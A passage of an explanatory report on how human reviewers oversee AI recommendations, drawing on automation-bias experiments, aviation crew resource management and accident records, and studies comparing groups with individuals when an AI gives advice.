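Cymek and colleagues think that people paired with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They point to a similar result with pilots, most of whom looked at a display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If this is right, reviewers could be inattentive even when an office's logs show that they kept each file open long enough and scrolled through every page. The office could detect this only by checking how many faults they catch.

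The finding is fragile, though. It is based on five defects per person, and the reported significance level appears to come from a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The gap may also have little to do with teamwork. For three quarters of the session, the robot had already marked every defect its partners came across, while people working alone were finding defects throughout. Searchers tend to miss things they rarely find. This low-prevalence effect could explain the gap without any loss of motivation, as could ordinary complacency about a reliable machine. Separating these explanations would require another group that saw the same marks from a human colleague, or from software that was not introduced as a partner.

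In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues propose the term "algorithmic loafing" for mindlessly following machine recommendations out of reluctance to analyse them. This overlaps heavily with automation bias, but "loafing" also implies that the same person would have tried harder without the machine. The circuit-board experiment shows how difficult that is to establish.

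### Does it help if people feel responsible?

The Berlin results give some reason to doubt that telling reviewers they are personally responsible is enough to prevent this. In the 2016 experiment, people with a partner checked a quarter less while reporting the same motivation. In the robot experiment, people said they felt responsible but still missed more.

The options people have seem to affect how responsible they feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, each working alone. The screen always listed six possible actions, but an AI system could grey out some as unsafe, so participants had six, four, two or one to choose from. They could also reject every available action. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

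People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. The single action had been the right one in the nine earlier emergencies, so this group also made the best and fastest decisions. Hardly anybody in any group used the option to reject everything, which would not have saved the drone.

A manager who receives a form with two signatures and one button marked "approve" is in much the same position as the people in Faas and colleagues' study who had only one action. Like them, the manager could refuse to press it. The study did not examine teams or measure how carefully people looked. Still, an office that wants a third judgement would do better to give the manager a real alternative, such as sending the file back with a question, and enough time to use it.

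Promising people individual feedback has better support than any appeal to conscience, since it restored both the checking and the benefit of having a second person. Perhaps it worked because it gave people a reason to do the work on each file, however responsible they felt in general.

### What "separately" could mean in the AI Act

These experiments are directly relevant to Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires at least two people to have "separately verified and confirmed" certain biometric identifications before an organisation acts on them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

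Suppose a system at a stadium entrance matches a visitor's face with a photograph of someone banned from the stadium, and two members of staff must confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away. One careful person is enough to prevent a mistake. But a person who barely looks will tend to confirm, because the system has already proposed the match. If both people loaf, they would therefore tend to confirm a false match and turn away the wrong person, which is the error the rule is meant to prevent.

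On the loosest reading of "separately", each person looks at the match and records an answer, but the second can see that the first has confirmed it. People in the 2022 chemical plant study cut back their checking under this arrangement. A stricter reading would hide the first answer until the second person had given theirs. Neither experiment with hidden results found loafing among people checking in sequence. The letter search gives no reason to expect that people will always catch more errors when answers are hidden, or that they will catch fewer, and software can hide the answers with almost no extra work.

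Hiding the answers would keep the two people from influencing each other, but both would still depend on the machine. Each would be in the same position as the students who checked circuit boards after Panda and missed about a third of the robot's errors. If two people each missed a third independently, about one error in nine would get past both. Checking faces is a different task, so the real figure could be much better or worse. It would probably be worse if the same poor photograph misled both people.

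A still stricter reading would have each person compare the two faces before learning the system's conclusion. That is difficult if staff only see pairs that the system has matched, since they can guess its answer from being shown the pair. The organisation could mix in pairs of different people who look alike, so that staff see false matches often enough to keep looking for them. It could also record how well each person tells faces apart and use that for individual feedback.

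## Rank, speaking up and crew resource management

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to get somebody to act on it. A clerk who notices a problem with a payment his manager has already approved may doubt what he saw, mention the problem so gently that it sounds unimportant, and then see the manager dismiss it.

A first officer went through all of these stages on 13 January 1982, when an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington in snow and crashed into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. Ice had blocked a sensor, so the instruments overstated engine power. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication* reprints part of the cockpit conversation. While the crew waited to take off, the first officer pointed out icicles on another plane and called de-icing "a losing battle". He suggested another look at the wings, and the captain replied that they would be going in a minute.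 During the take-off run, the first officer said that the engine readings didn't seem right, and the captain said they were right. The first officer disagreed once more, then after seven seconds of silence added, "maybe it is."

He had been right about the instruments. But he never told the captain to stop, and the captain never asked what was worrying him.

### Which errors go unchallenged

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The crews made 302 errors, and 70 of these were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

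Airline pilots usually take turns flying, with one at the controls while the other monitors. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Captains often take over in bad weather, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which weather or a similar factor might explain who was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot flew half the time, the captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 accidents by chance about once in 270 tries.

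The NTSB drew no conclusion from this. Rank could explain it, since correcting a captain takes more nerve than correcting a first officer. Workload could also explain it. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the aircraft themselves.

The kinds of error that went unchallenged are more revealing.

| Type of error | Errors made | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
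|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the wrong height or position | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The true shares may be higher, because the evidence was sometimes too thin to show whether anyone had objected. Still, the difference between decisions and procedures is large. A first officer who points out a skipped checklist is correcting a slip that nobody can dispute, while one who tells the captain to abandon a landing is questioning the captain's judgement.

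Most of the unchallenged decisions were also omissions, in which the captain should have acted and hadn't. Omissions are awkward to challenge because there is no obvious moment when waiting becomes a mistake, and a first officer can keep hoping that the captain is about to act.

Airlines try to create that moment by setting heights during the approach, such as 500 feet, at which the speed and rate of descent must be within fixed limits. If they are not, the crew should "go around", which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The first officer then only has to report a number. But captains in these accidents failed to go around 16 times, and eight of those were on approaches outside such limits, so having the rule was not enough.

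The NTSB could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job, so some of them may not have known enough to recognise a bad decision. The sample also contains only accidents, so it leaves out flights on which the first officer spoke up and the captain safely abandoned the landing.

Formal rank doesn't always decide who defers to whom. At Detroit in 1990, a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway and a Boeing 727 hit it. The NTSB attributed the collision partly to "a virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's two pilots. On the Vincennes, the information coordinator similarly led colleagues who outranked him.

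### Hints and commands

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how pilots word a correction. They gave 157 male pilots from three American airlines descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake, such as flying towards a thunderstorm. Each wrote down exactly what he would say.

| Type of request | Example from the cockpit | A version for the grant office |
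|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Stop this payment. |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | We need to hold this payment. |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Let's ring the builder. |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | I think it would be wise to check the address. |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | How do you want to deal with the address? |
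| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | That house is a long way from this one. |

Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted. When the risk was high, captains gave even more commands, and first officers used "we need to" in 16% of their requests, up from 4%, but still hinted most often. In high-risk incidents, first officers were more indirect about mistakes that would badly embarrass the captain than about less embarrassing ones.

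Rank mattered more than gender or nationality. Female captains gave commands and female first officers hinted, just as the men did. Pilots from three European countries showed the same pattern, but with a smaller gap between the ranks. The smaller gap was surprising because earlier surveys of pilots' attitudes had suggested that European crews were more hierarchical than American ones.

A captain may miss a hint, taking a remark about the weather as only a remark, or may understand it but mistake politeness for uncertainty. Fischer cites the linguist Charlotte Linde, who analyzed crews' conversations and found that captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion if it was indirect.

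But first officers may have good reason to avoid commands. Fischer and Orasanu asked another 63 pilots how effective each type of request would be if a colleague of the other rank used it on them. Captains rated hints from first officers as more effective than commands. Both ranks rated "we need to" highly and preferred it to a command even when the risk was high. They also rated any request as more effective, and no less direct, when it included a reason.

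These were opinions about written sentences, and a captain is unlikely to overlook a hint when reading it in a questionnaire. "Effective" also meant keeping a good atmosphere in the cockpit, which favours politeness. Even so, "we need to hold this payment, because the invoice is for a different house" seems a good model for the clerk, because it names the action, gives the manager something to check and doesn't sound like an order.

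### What cockpit recordings show

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, collected transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, because interviews and questionnaires can't show what people say when they are in real danger. Research assistants marked each remark in which a pilot or flight engineer raised a hazard, then classified how the others responded in the next three turns of the conversation.

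A crew member raised a concern in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was the bombing of an Air India flight. So it is wrong to assume that crews crash because everybody keeps quiet.

However, the coders counted a single remark as a concern, even if it came from the captain or came far too late. For example, United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978. As the engines failed, the first officer said that they couldn't reach any airport, and the captain told him to declare an emergency. The coders classified this as a concern that led to immediate action, which it did, but the crew had needed to act on the fuel much earlier.

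Crews responded to concerns better than accounts of overbearing captains suggest. In 82 accidents every response was favourable, while in 33 the crew repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. On Kalitta flight 808, for example, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light on the ground, and the aircraft stalled. Junior crew members raised fewer concerns when the response was poor, but this explained less than 5% of the variation between accidents.

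Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains, and that listening improved after airlines began training crews in teamwork around 1981. The printed statistics don't support either claim. Taken at face value, results of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time for the first claim and a fifth for the second, but the paper prints far smaller probabilities beside them. There may be a misprint, or the tests may have compared something else.

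National culture had a limited effect. Noort and colleagues used a standard index of power distance, the extent to which people in a country accept that power is unequal. Junior crew at airlines from high-scoring countries were less likely to voice a concern. A difference of 50 points, about half the scale, reduced the odds by roughly a third. But captains at those airlines were no worse at listening to junior crew.

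Like the NTSB's study, the recordings leave out any concern that prevented an accident. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) examined 412 incidents of varying severity and found that good listening helped teams recover an accurate picture of the situation, which made the incidents less severe. A related analysis by Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, stresses engaging with what the person has said. A manager does this by asking the clerk "which address?" If the manager only replies "noted", the clerk may reasonably conclude that the matter is closed.

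### Korean Air flight 801

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul hit a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Many people know the accident from Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008). The cockpit recording only partly supports the book's explanation that the crew was too deferential to correct its captain.

According to the NTSB, the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, and the crew had been told so. The captain therefore had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet and then above 1,440 feet until he passed a radio beacon on the hill, before he could go down to 560 feet. The beacon also gave the crew their distance from a point 3.3 nautical miles before the airport, whereas in their simulator training the distance had always been measured from the airport.

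The captain expected to see the runway, so he explained the instrument approach only briefly, which left the first officer and flight engineer without a clear idea of what to monitor. He was also tired and had said so about 20 minutes before the crash.

As they approached, the flight engineer asked whether the beam was working and the captain said it was. The first officer said it was "not useable". Half a minute later the captain agreed that it was unreliable and asked for 1,440 feet to be set as the next height. But he then flew too early below 2,000 feet, and again below 1,440 feet, and nobody objected.

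| Seconds before impact | Height above sea level | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1,400 feet | An automatic voice announced 1,000 feet above the ground. |
| 40 | | The captain asked again whether the beam was working. The recording contains no answer. |
| 26 | About 1,100 feet | The automatic voice announced 500 feet. The flight engineer said "eh?" in astonishment but went on with the checklist. |
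| 12 | 840 feet | The automatic voice announced "minimums". Nobody discussed it. |
| 8 | | The first officer dismissed a warning about the rate of descent as "okay". |
| 6 | 730 feet | The first officer said, "let's make a missed approach." |
| 4 | About 680 feet | The captain began to go around. |

The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the captain had gone around at the "minimums" call. If the captain had climbed aggressively when the first officer spoke, the aircraft might just have cleared it.

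In Fischer and Orasanu's scheme, the first officer's words were a crew suggestion rather than a hint, and the captain acted on them within a few seconds. The silence before that needs explaining. The NTSB named the failure to monitor and challenge the captain as a cause of the accident, but could not determine why it happened. His briefing may have prepared the other two crew members poorly, they may have shared his mistake about where they were, or they may have seen the error and been unwilling to confront him. The first officer's "okay" eight seconds before impact suggests that he did not yet know how much danger they were in.

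Gladwell also emphasizes that, 18 minutes before the crash, the first officer asked the captain whether he thought it was raining more in the area. Gladwell reads this as a coded warning against relying on seeing the runway. Perhaps it was, but the captain acted on it as a comment about rain, and his next words were an instruction to ask for a route around the weather.

Rank was at most one part of this accident. A system at the Guam radar station should have alerted controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had deliberately restricted it. The NTSB concluded that without the restriction, the system would have warned controllers 64 seconds before impact, enough time for them to alert the crew and for the crew to climb.

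The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the NTSB's list of conclusions, includes one about who should fly. In a "monitored approach", the first officer flies and an experienced captain monitors and prompts. This gives the job of correcting to the captain, who finds it easier. The grant office could do the same by having the clerk decide and the manager check the decision, provided the manager really does check it.

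### How crew resource management began

Crew resource management (CRM) grew out of accidents in which a working aircraft crashed even though someone on board knew at least part of what was needed to save it. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began take-off in fog while a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, and the captain said emphatically that it was. The collision killed 583 people. At Portland the following year, the captain of United 173 circled for about an hour while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times but never made him see how urgent it was, and ten people died when the plane crashed.

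In 1979 NASA held a workshop for airlines and researchers on "resource management on the flight deck", where resources included people as well as equipment. A NASA simulator study by the physician H. P. Ruffell Smith, published the same year, had found that crews with similar technical skills differed greatly in how well they divided the work and shared information. United Airlines started the first comprehensive training programme in 1981.

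Early courses borrowed from management training and tried to change pilots' personal styles. Some pilots hated the courses and called them charm school. Later versions dealt with specific cockpit tasks, and "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management" as airlines included cabin crew and others. By the late 1990s, trainers were presenting the training as a way to manage error. They assumed that everybody makes mistakes, which gives a captain less reason to take a correction personally.

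CRM training was still voluntary for American airlines when the NTSB published its 1994 study. The FAA advised them to begin with a course on the basic ideas, let crews practise in a simulator with feedback, and keep reinforcing the skills. It made the training compulsory for airline crews later in the decade.

### What crews learn

In a good briefing, the leader tells the others what should happen, so that they can recognise when it doesn't. The captain of Korean Air 801 could have said, "We stay above 1,440 feet until the beacon. Tell me if I go lower." In the grant office, the manager might start the day by saying that the AI does not compare addresses and that nobody should approve a payment until someone has compared them.

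Crews also learn to cross-check. One pilot sets an altitude and the other reads it back, or the monitoring pilot calls out whenever the speed leaves an agreed range. These calls are routine, so a pilot can make one without accusing the other.

Graded assertiveness gives junior members a way to become more direct in steps, without starting with a confrontation. One common version has four steps: ask a question, state the concern, propose a different action, and take whatever emergency action is available. The clerk could ask, "Is this the right house?" If the manager doesn't deal with it, he could say that the address on the invoice is different, then that they need to hold the payment. As a last resort, he could refuse to sign. The steps matter because a person who has only practised hinting tends to repeat the hint. They also take time, so a crew member who sees the ground six seconds away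 has to start with the last one.

Captains, for their part, practise asking for other people's views before giving their own, thanking someone who raises a false alarm, and saying what they will do about a concern. This training is still needed. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to abandon an approach, the NTSB asked the FAA to require more role-play. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB wanted first officers to practise voicing concerns assertively and captains to practise leading in a way that supports them.

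### Does the training work?

Researchers usually evaluate training at four levels: whether people liked it, whether they learned anything, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. The evidence for CRM gets weaker at each successive level.

Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of crew resource management training in a 2008 meta-analysis. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) combined evaluations from emergency departments, operating theatres and other acute care in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*. By convention, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is medium, and one of 0.8 or more is large.

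| What researchers measured | O'Connor and colleagues | O'Dea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to the course | Positive | Positive |
| Attitudes | Large effect | Small effect |
| Knowledge | Medium effect | Large effect |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Large effect |

A large effect on behaviour is encouraging, but much of it was measured in simulators, where people know they are being watched. It is also little evidence of how they will behave two years later. Researchers at the University of Texas found that attitudes slipped back without further training, and that a small minority of pilots were more hostile to the course's ideas after taking it than before.

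Eduardo Salas and colleagues were more cautious. Their 2001 review of 58 evaluations found that trainees generally liked CRM, learned from it and changed their behaviour. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) added 28 more evaluations, from medicine and offshore oil as well as aviation. Trainees still liked it, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. Neither review could establish whether CRM had improved safety.

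Accidents are too rare to show whether the training prevents them. The NTSB's 37 accidents occurred over 13 years. If half of all American airline crews had been trained throughout that period, and training prevented a fifth of such accidents, untrained crews would have had about 18 accidents on average and trained crews about 15. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about half the time. Even if training halved the risk, 13 years might not have been long enough to show it.

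The accident rate fell as airlines introduced CRM, but no experiment isolated CRM's effect. Airlines introduced it at different times and in different forms, while also getting better simulators, warning systems and aircraft, so no one can say how much of the fall was due to CRM.

Accident cases are weak evidence of whether CRM works. When a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls in 1989, the crew and an off-duty instructor steered it to Sioux City using the engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, and the captain gave CRM much of the credit. But the GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found that pilots' performance was a partial cause of about 30% of them. In at least a third of those, the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. That could mean the training was poor, or that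 investigators can find bad teamwork in almost any crash once they know how it ended.

Hospitals have many more bad outcomes to count. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied team training based on CRM in American veterans' hospitals. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% in 34 that had not, but the trained hospitals were not chosen at random. In France, Antoine Duclos and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 31 hospitals to receive similar training or not. Major complications fell from 8.8% to 5.5% of patients in the trained hospitals and from 7.9% to 5.4% in the others. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

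CRM probably improves how people work together, at least for a while, and it may well prevent accidents. But an organisation that adopts it should not count it as a safety measure of known strength, the way it might count a second independent reader.

### Crews that have recently flown together

In 1986, Clayton Foushee and colleagues at NASA studied fatigue by comparing crews who flew a simulator before a trip with crews who flew it straight after one. The tired crews did better. They had just spent several days flying together, and when the researchers compared crews by whether they had recently flown together, those who had made fewer serious errors.

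The NTSB looked for the same effect in its accidents. Of the 15 with available data, 11 happened on the pilots' first day together. First days made up about 7% of crew days at one of the two airlines that supplied comparable figures and 30% at the other. Even at the higher rate, one would expect only four or five such accidents. Seven of 16 accidents happened on the pilots' first flight together, when one would expect one or two at most based on the airlines' schedules.

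These comparisons are rough, because the NTSB lacked the information for more than half of the accidents and the airlines' figures came from a single month in 1993. But the comparisons agree with the simulator study. A plausible explanation is that pilots who have flown together know what the other normally does, so they notice sooner when something is off. A first officer may also have learned that this captain doesn't react badly to being challenged.

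Familiar colleagues can still share a wrong assumption, as the grant office's three reviewers did about what their AI checks. But Foushee's result suggests that people working together for the first time need a fuller briefing.

### Teams that work with an AI agent

An AI's recommendation can discourage dissent the way a senior colleague's stated opinion does. A clerk who doubts the recommendation can reasonably wonder whether it reflects something he missed, just as the Air Florida first officer wondered about the engine instruments.

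Much of CRM applies here unchanged. The clerk can state the fact that conflicts with the recommendation and say what he wants to do about it. The manager can treat an objection to the AI as information about the file, and open the file before answering. Giving staff an easy way to pause a payment would also help, because it is easier to ask for time to check than to tell a manager that both the manager and the system are wrong.

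The AI may also change how people talk to each other. Nadine Bienefeld and colleagues watched 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, working in teams, treat a simulated patient with the help of an AI agent. They recorded where team members got information, how often they proposed new explanations for the patient's condition, and how often they spoke up with concerns or suggestions.

Getting more information from the AI was associated with more new explanations and more speaking up, but only in the teams that performed better. Getting more information from human colleagues was associated with fewer new explanations and less speaking up, however well the team performed.

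These findings don't show that staff should consult the AI instead of each other. Nobody assigned the teams to use it more or less, so the cause could run in several directions. A team that is already struggling may ask more questions and have fewer ideas. Good teams may be better at turning an answer from the AI into something worth discussing. The AI's answer may have given a junior member something to point to, which makes an objection less personal. Speaking up was also measured by what people said, so a team could do well on it and still be wrong.

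Bienefeld and colleagues point out that an AI agent of this kind cannot press a point with the team, so a person has to raise it. The automatic voice on Korean Air 801 had the same limitation. It announced "minimums" in time to save the aircraft, but nobody in the cockpit said anything about it for the next three seconds. A team can deal with this by assigning one person to read out each warning and another to answer it, whatever their ranks.

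## Groups and individuals compared when an AI gives advice

Having three people review every file costs the grant office about three times as much as having one. That expense is easier to justify if a group handles an AI's advice better than a single person does. Three experiments compared the two directly, and their results differed. In one, adding a second person made no difference. In another, groups followed the AI more than individuals did. In the third, the AI misled groups less often than individuals.

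### Two people watching the same instruments

Skitka tested this for NASA with a simple flight simulation. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft reached a marked point, and which button to press. They knew that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

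In one experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid, which failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid still helped overall, with students who had it responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid, as they might onto a colleague, made more errors.

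Another experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors). Having a second person made no significant difference to either error rate.

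An experiment of this size could have failed to detect a small benefit, but probably not a large one. If each person missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six) and the two erred independently, a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six. Loafing may explain part of the shortfall, but the co-pilot also had sums to do and had only ten seconds to tell the pilot about a gauge before it returned to normal.

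Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Some participants were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others were told that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. This group averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which made no difference.

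None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to check when the AI fails to report a problem. A clerk who has learned about automation bias may look twice at a recommendation to refuse a grant, but an empty problem list doesn't prompt him to look again. He would need a routine for searching the file whatever the AI reports.

NASA ran a companion study with professional pilots in a more realistic simulator, and two-person crews made these errors too. But no pilots flew alone, so the study couldn't show whether a second pilot helped. In the published version of the student experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error. This is a slightly stronger claim than saying that the experiment found no significant difference.

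Making people accountable did not clearly help either. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers held trained pilots accountable in airline-style cockpits, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been held accountable, checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared, as some of the Vincennes's crew may have done.

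### Groups that followed the AI more

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several American states have used. They first practised on eight defendants and learned the outcomes, so they could see that COMPAS was right about only five.

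The participants then judged six more defendants without feedback, for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer. Ninety-three worked alone, and the others formed 92 groups that had to agree on each answer in an online chat. The researchers wanted groups of three, but dropouts left 43 groups with two members.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
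| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Answered correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups had less under-reliance and more over-reliance than individuals, and the small difference in accuracy was not significant. The two changes nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the experiment. Per 100 defendants, the groups gained about seven correct answers by following good advice more often and lost six or seven by following bad advice more often. If COMPAS had been right 90% of the time, the groups would have gained about 12 correct answers and lost one or two from the same changes.

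A group can therefore be more accurate overall than individuals but worse at oversight. The main reason for having reviewers is to catch wrong recommendations, and groups overruled only 32% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 47% for individuals.

The groups did have some advantages. They were more confident when they rightly overruled the AI. They also had a smaller gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants, at about two percentage points, while people working alone were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants. Other measures of fairness showed no significant difference.

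### The AI as starting point and tiebreaker

Every chat opened with an automatic message giving the AI's prediction, and some groups began by discussing it. One started with "I agree with the machine prediction." A group that begins this way can easily spend its time on whether the prediction is reasonable and never ask what it would have concluded from the profile alone. Other members formed their own view first and then cited the AI as support.

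Some groups also let the AI settle disagreements. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Chiang and colleagues list this among several ways the AI affected discussions, but a rough calculation suggests it could explain nearly all of the extra reliance.

Suppose each member leans towards the AI's answer 60% of the time, as people working alone did. Groups of three that go with the majority would then choose the AI's answer 65% of the time. Pairs would disagree 48% of the time, and if they always settled disagreements by going with the AI, they would choose its answer 84% of the time. The average across the 49 groups of three and 43 pairs would be 74%, and the actual figure was 73%. The same calculation gives 65% for how often groups would follow the AI's wrong predictions and 77% for its right ones, close to the actual 68% and 76%.

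The calculation assumes that members' views are independent and that every divided pair followed the AI, which the chats don't establish. But it shows that groups can follow an AI more even if no member trusts it more. In the grant office, what happens when the clerk and surveyor disagree may matter more than how much either trusts the AI. If the AI's recommendation stands by default, it will be followed in most disagreements. Holding the payment until someone has checked the disputed fact would avoid this.

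Groups whose members judged defendants in different ways relied on the AI less than like-minded groups did, but they were no more accurate. Choosing a team that will disagree with the AI is therefore not enough to improve accuracy.

### Groups that the AI misled less often

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had written its answers in advance, 13 right and six wrong. They made the first nine correct to build trust.

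Every student first answered each puzzle privately. Then 22 students saw the AI's answer and decided alone, while the others decided in teams of four. Some teams saw the AI's answer and then talked for two minutes. Others talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the AI's answer, and had one more minute to reconsider.

Students working alone with the AI solved 69% of the puzzles, about the same as the AI's 68%. Teams that saw the advice before talking solved 79%, and teams that talked first solved 75%. Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They were about as likely as individuals to reject correct advice and keep a wrong answer, so they don't seem to have simply distrusted the AI.

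This is encouraging but rests on very few teams. The paper reports six, although its statistics are consistent with seven. Neither type of team beat the AI by a statistically significant margin.

Natali and colleagues also conclude that discussion with peers improved performance most, but their figures cast doubt on this. In the teams that talked first, combining the members' private answers by a weighted vote would have produced 38 errors. Discussion reduced that to 32, and the final round, with the AI's advice and an extra minute of talking, reduced it to 19. The extra talking may have contributed to that last improvement, but the advice seems to have helped these teams more than the first discussion did.

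### Why the two results differ

| | Reoffending experiment | Puzzle experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Could a member prove the answer? | No | Usually |
| Share of advice that was right | 57% | 68% |
| Members' answers before seeing advice | None | Private answers |
| Groups | Two or three people in an anonymous online chat | Four students meeting in person |
| Evidence of over-reliance | The group's answer matched the AI's wrong answer | The group gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one |

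The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured reliance differently. Chiang and colleagues counted every answer that matched a wrong AI prediction, even if the group would have made the same mistake without the AI. Natali and colleagues counted only cases in which people changed a right answer to follow wrong advice. A group could easily do badly on one measure and well on the other.

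The quality of the advice is unlikely to explain this. The puzzle advice was better and began with nine right answers in a row, so those teams should have relied on it more.

The task probably mattered a good deal. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, even if the AI disagrees. Nobody can show that a particular defendant will reoffend, so a disagreement is harder to resolve, and deferring to the AI is a convenient way to end it. The grant office faces both kinds of question. A reviewer who notices the wrong address can settle the matter by pointing to it. Judging whether $9,000 is an honest price is more like predicting a crime, so a group may give less protection on that question.

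Private answers may also have helped, because each student had a position before seeing the AI's. But neither experiment varied any of these features alone, so the relative importance of the task and the private answers is still a guess.

### Showing a second opinion

Getting a second opinion takes less effort than holding a group discussion. One person still decides, but sees a colleague's answer beside the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this arrangement by asking people whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI judged each of the 20 reviews and got 15 right.

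In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the answer of a peer who had judged the reviews without the AI. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time. Even with the peers who agreed most, participants followed wrong advice 12 percentage points less often and rejected right advice six points more often than those who saw no peer's answer. Both effects tended to be larger when peers disagreed more with the AI. Participants also took longer when the peer agreed with the AI half the time or less. Accuracy did not change significantly.

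The rise in under-reliance was smaller than the fall in over-reliance, but it affected three times as many reviews. Reducing over-reliance by twelve points in the quarter of reviews where the AI was wrong adds three correct answers per hundred reviews, while increasing under-reliance by six points in the other three-quarters removes four or five. With these effects, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues note more generally that the more accurate the AI is, the more likely a routine second opinion is to do harm.

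A peer's disagreement reduced people's reliance on the AI whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, so they seem to have treated disagreement as a sign that the AI was unreliable, without working out who was right. In a second experiment with 516 people, whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI made little difference.

Many participants can't have learned much from the reviews themselves. Each review was nearly 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole first experiment in just under three minutes. Reading all 20 reviews in that time would mean reading about 2,000 words a minute. The results may therefore apply better to reviewers who skim than to those who read in full.

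In a third experiment with 336 people, some could click a button to request a peer's opinion. Just over a third of them ever used it. The researchers compared 31 people who had requested opinions from the more agreeable peers with similar people who had no button. Those who asked followed 47% of the wrong advice, while the others followed 61%. Under-reliance did not rise significantly among those who asked.

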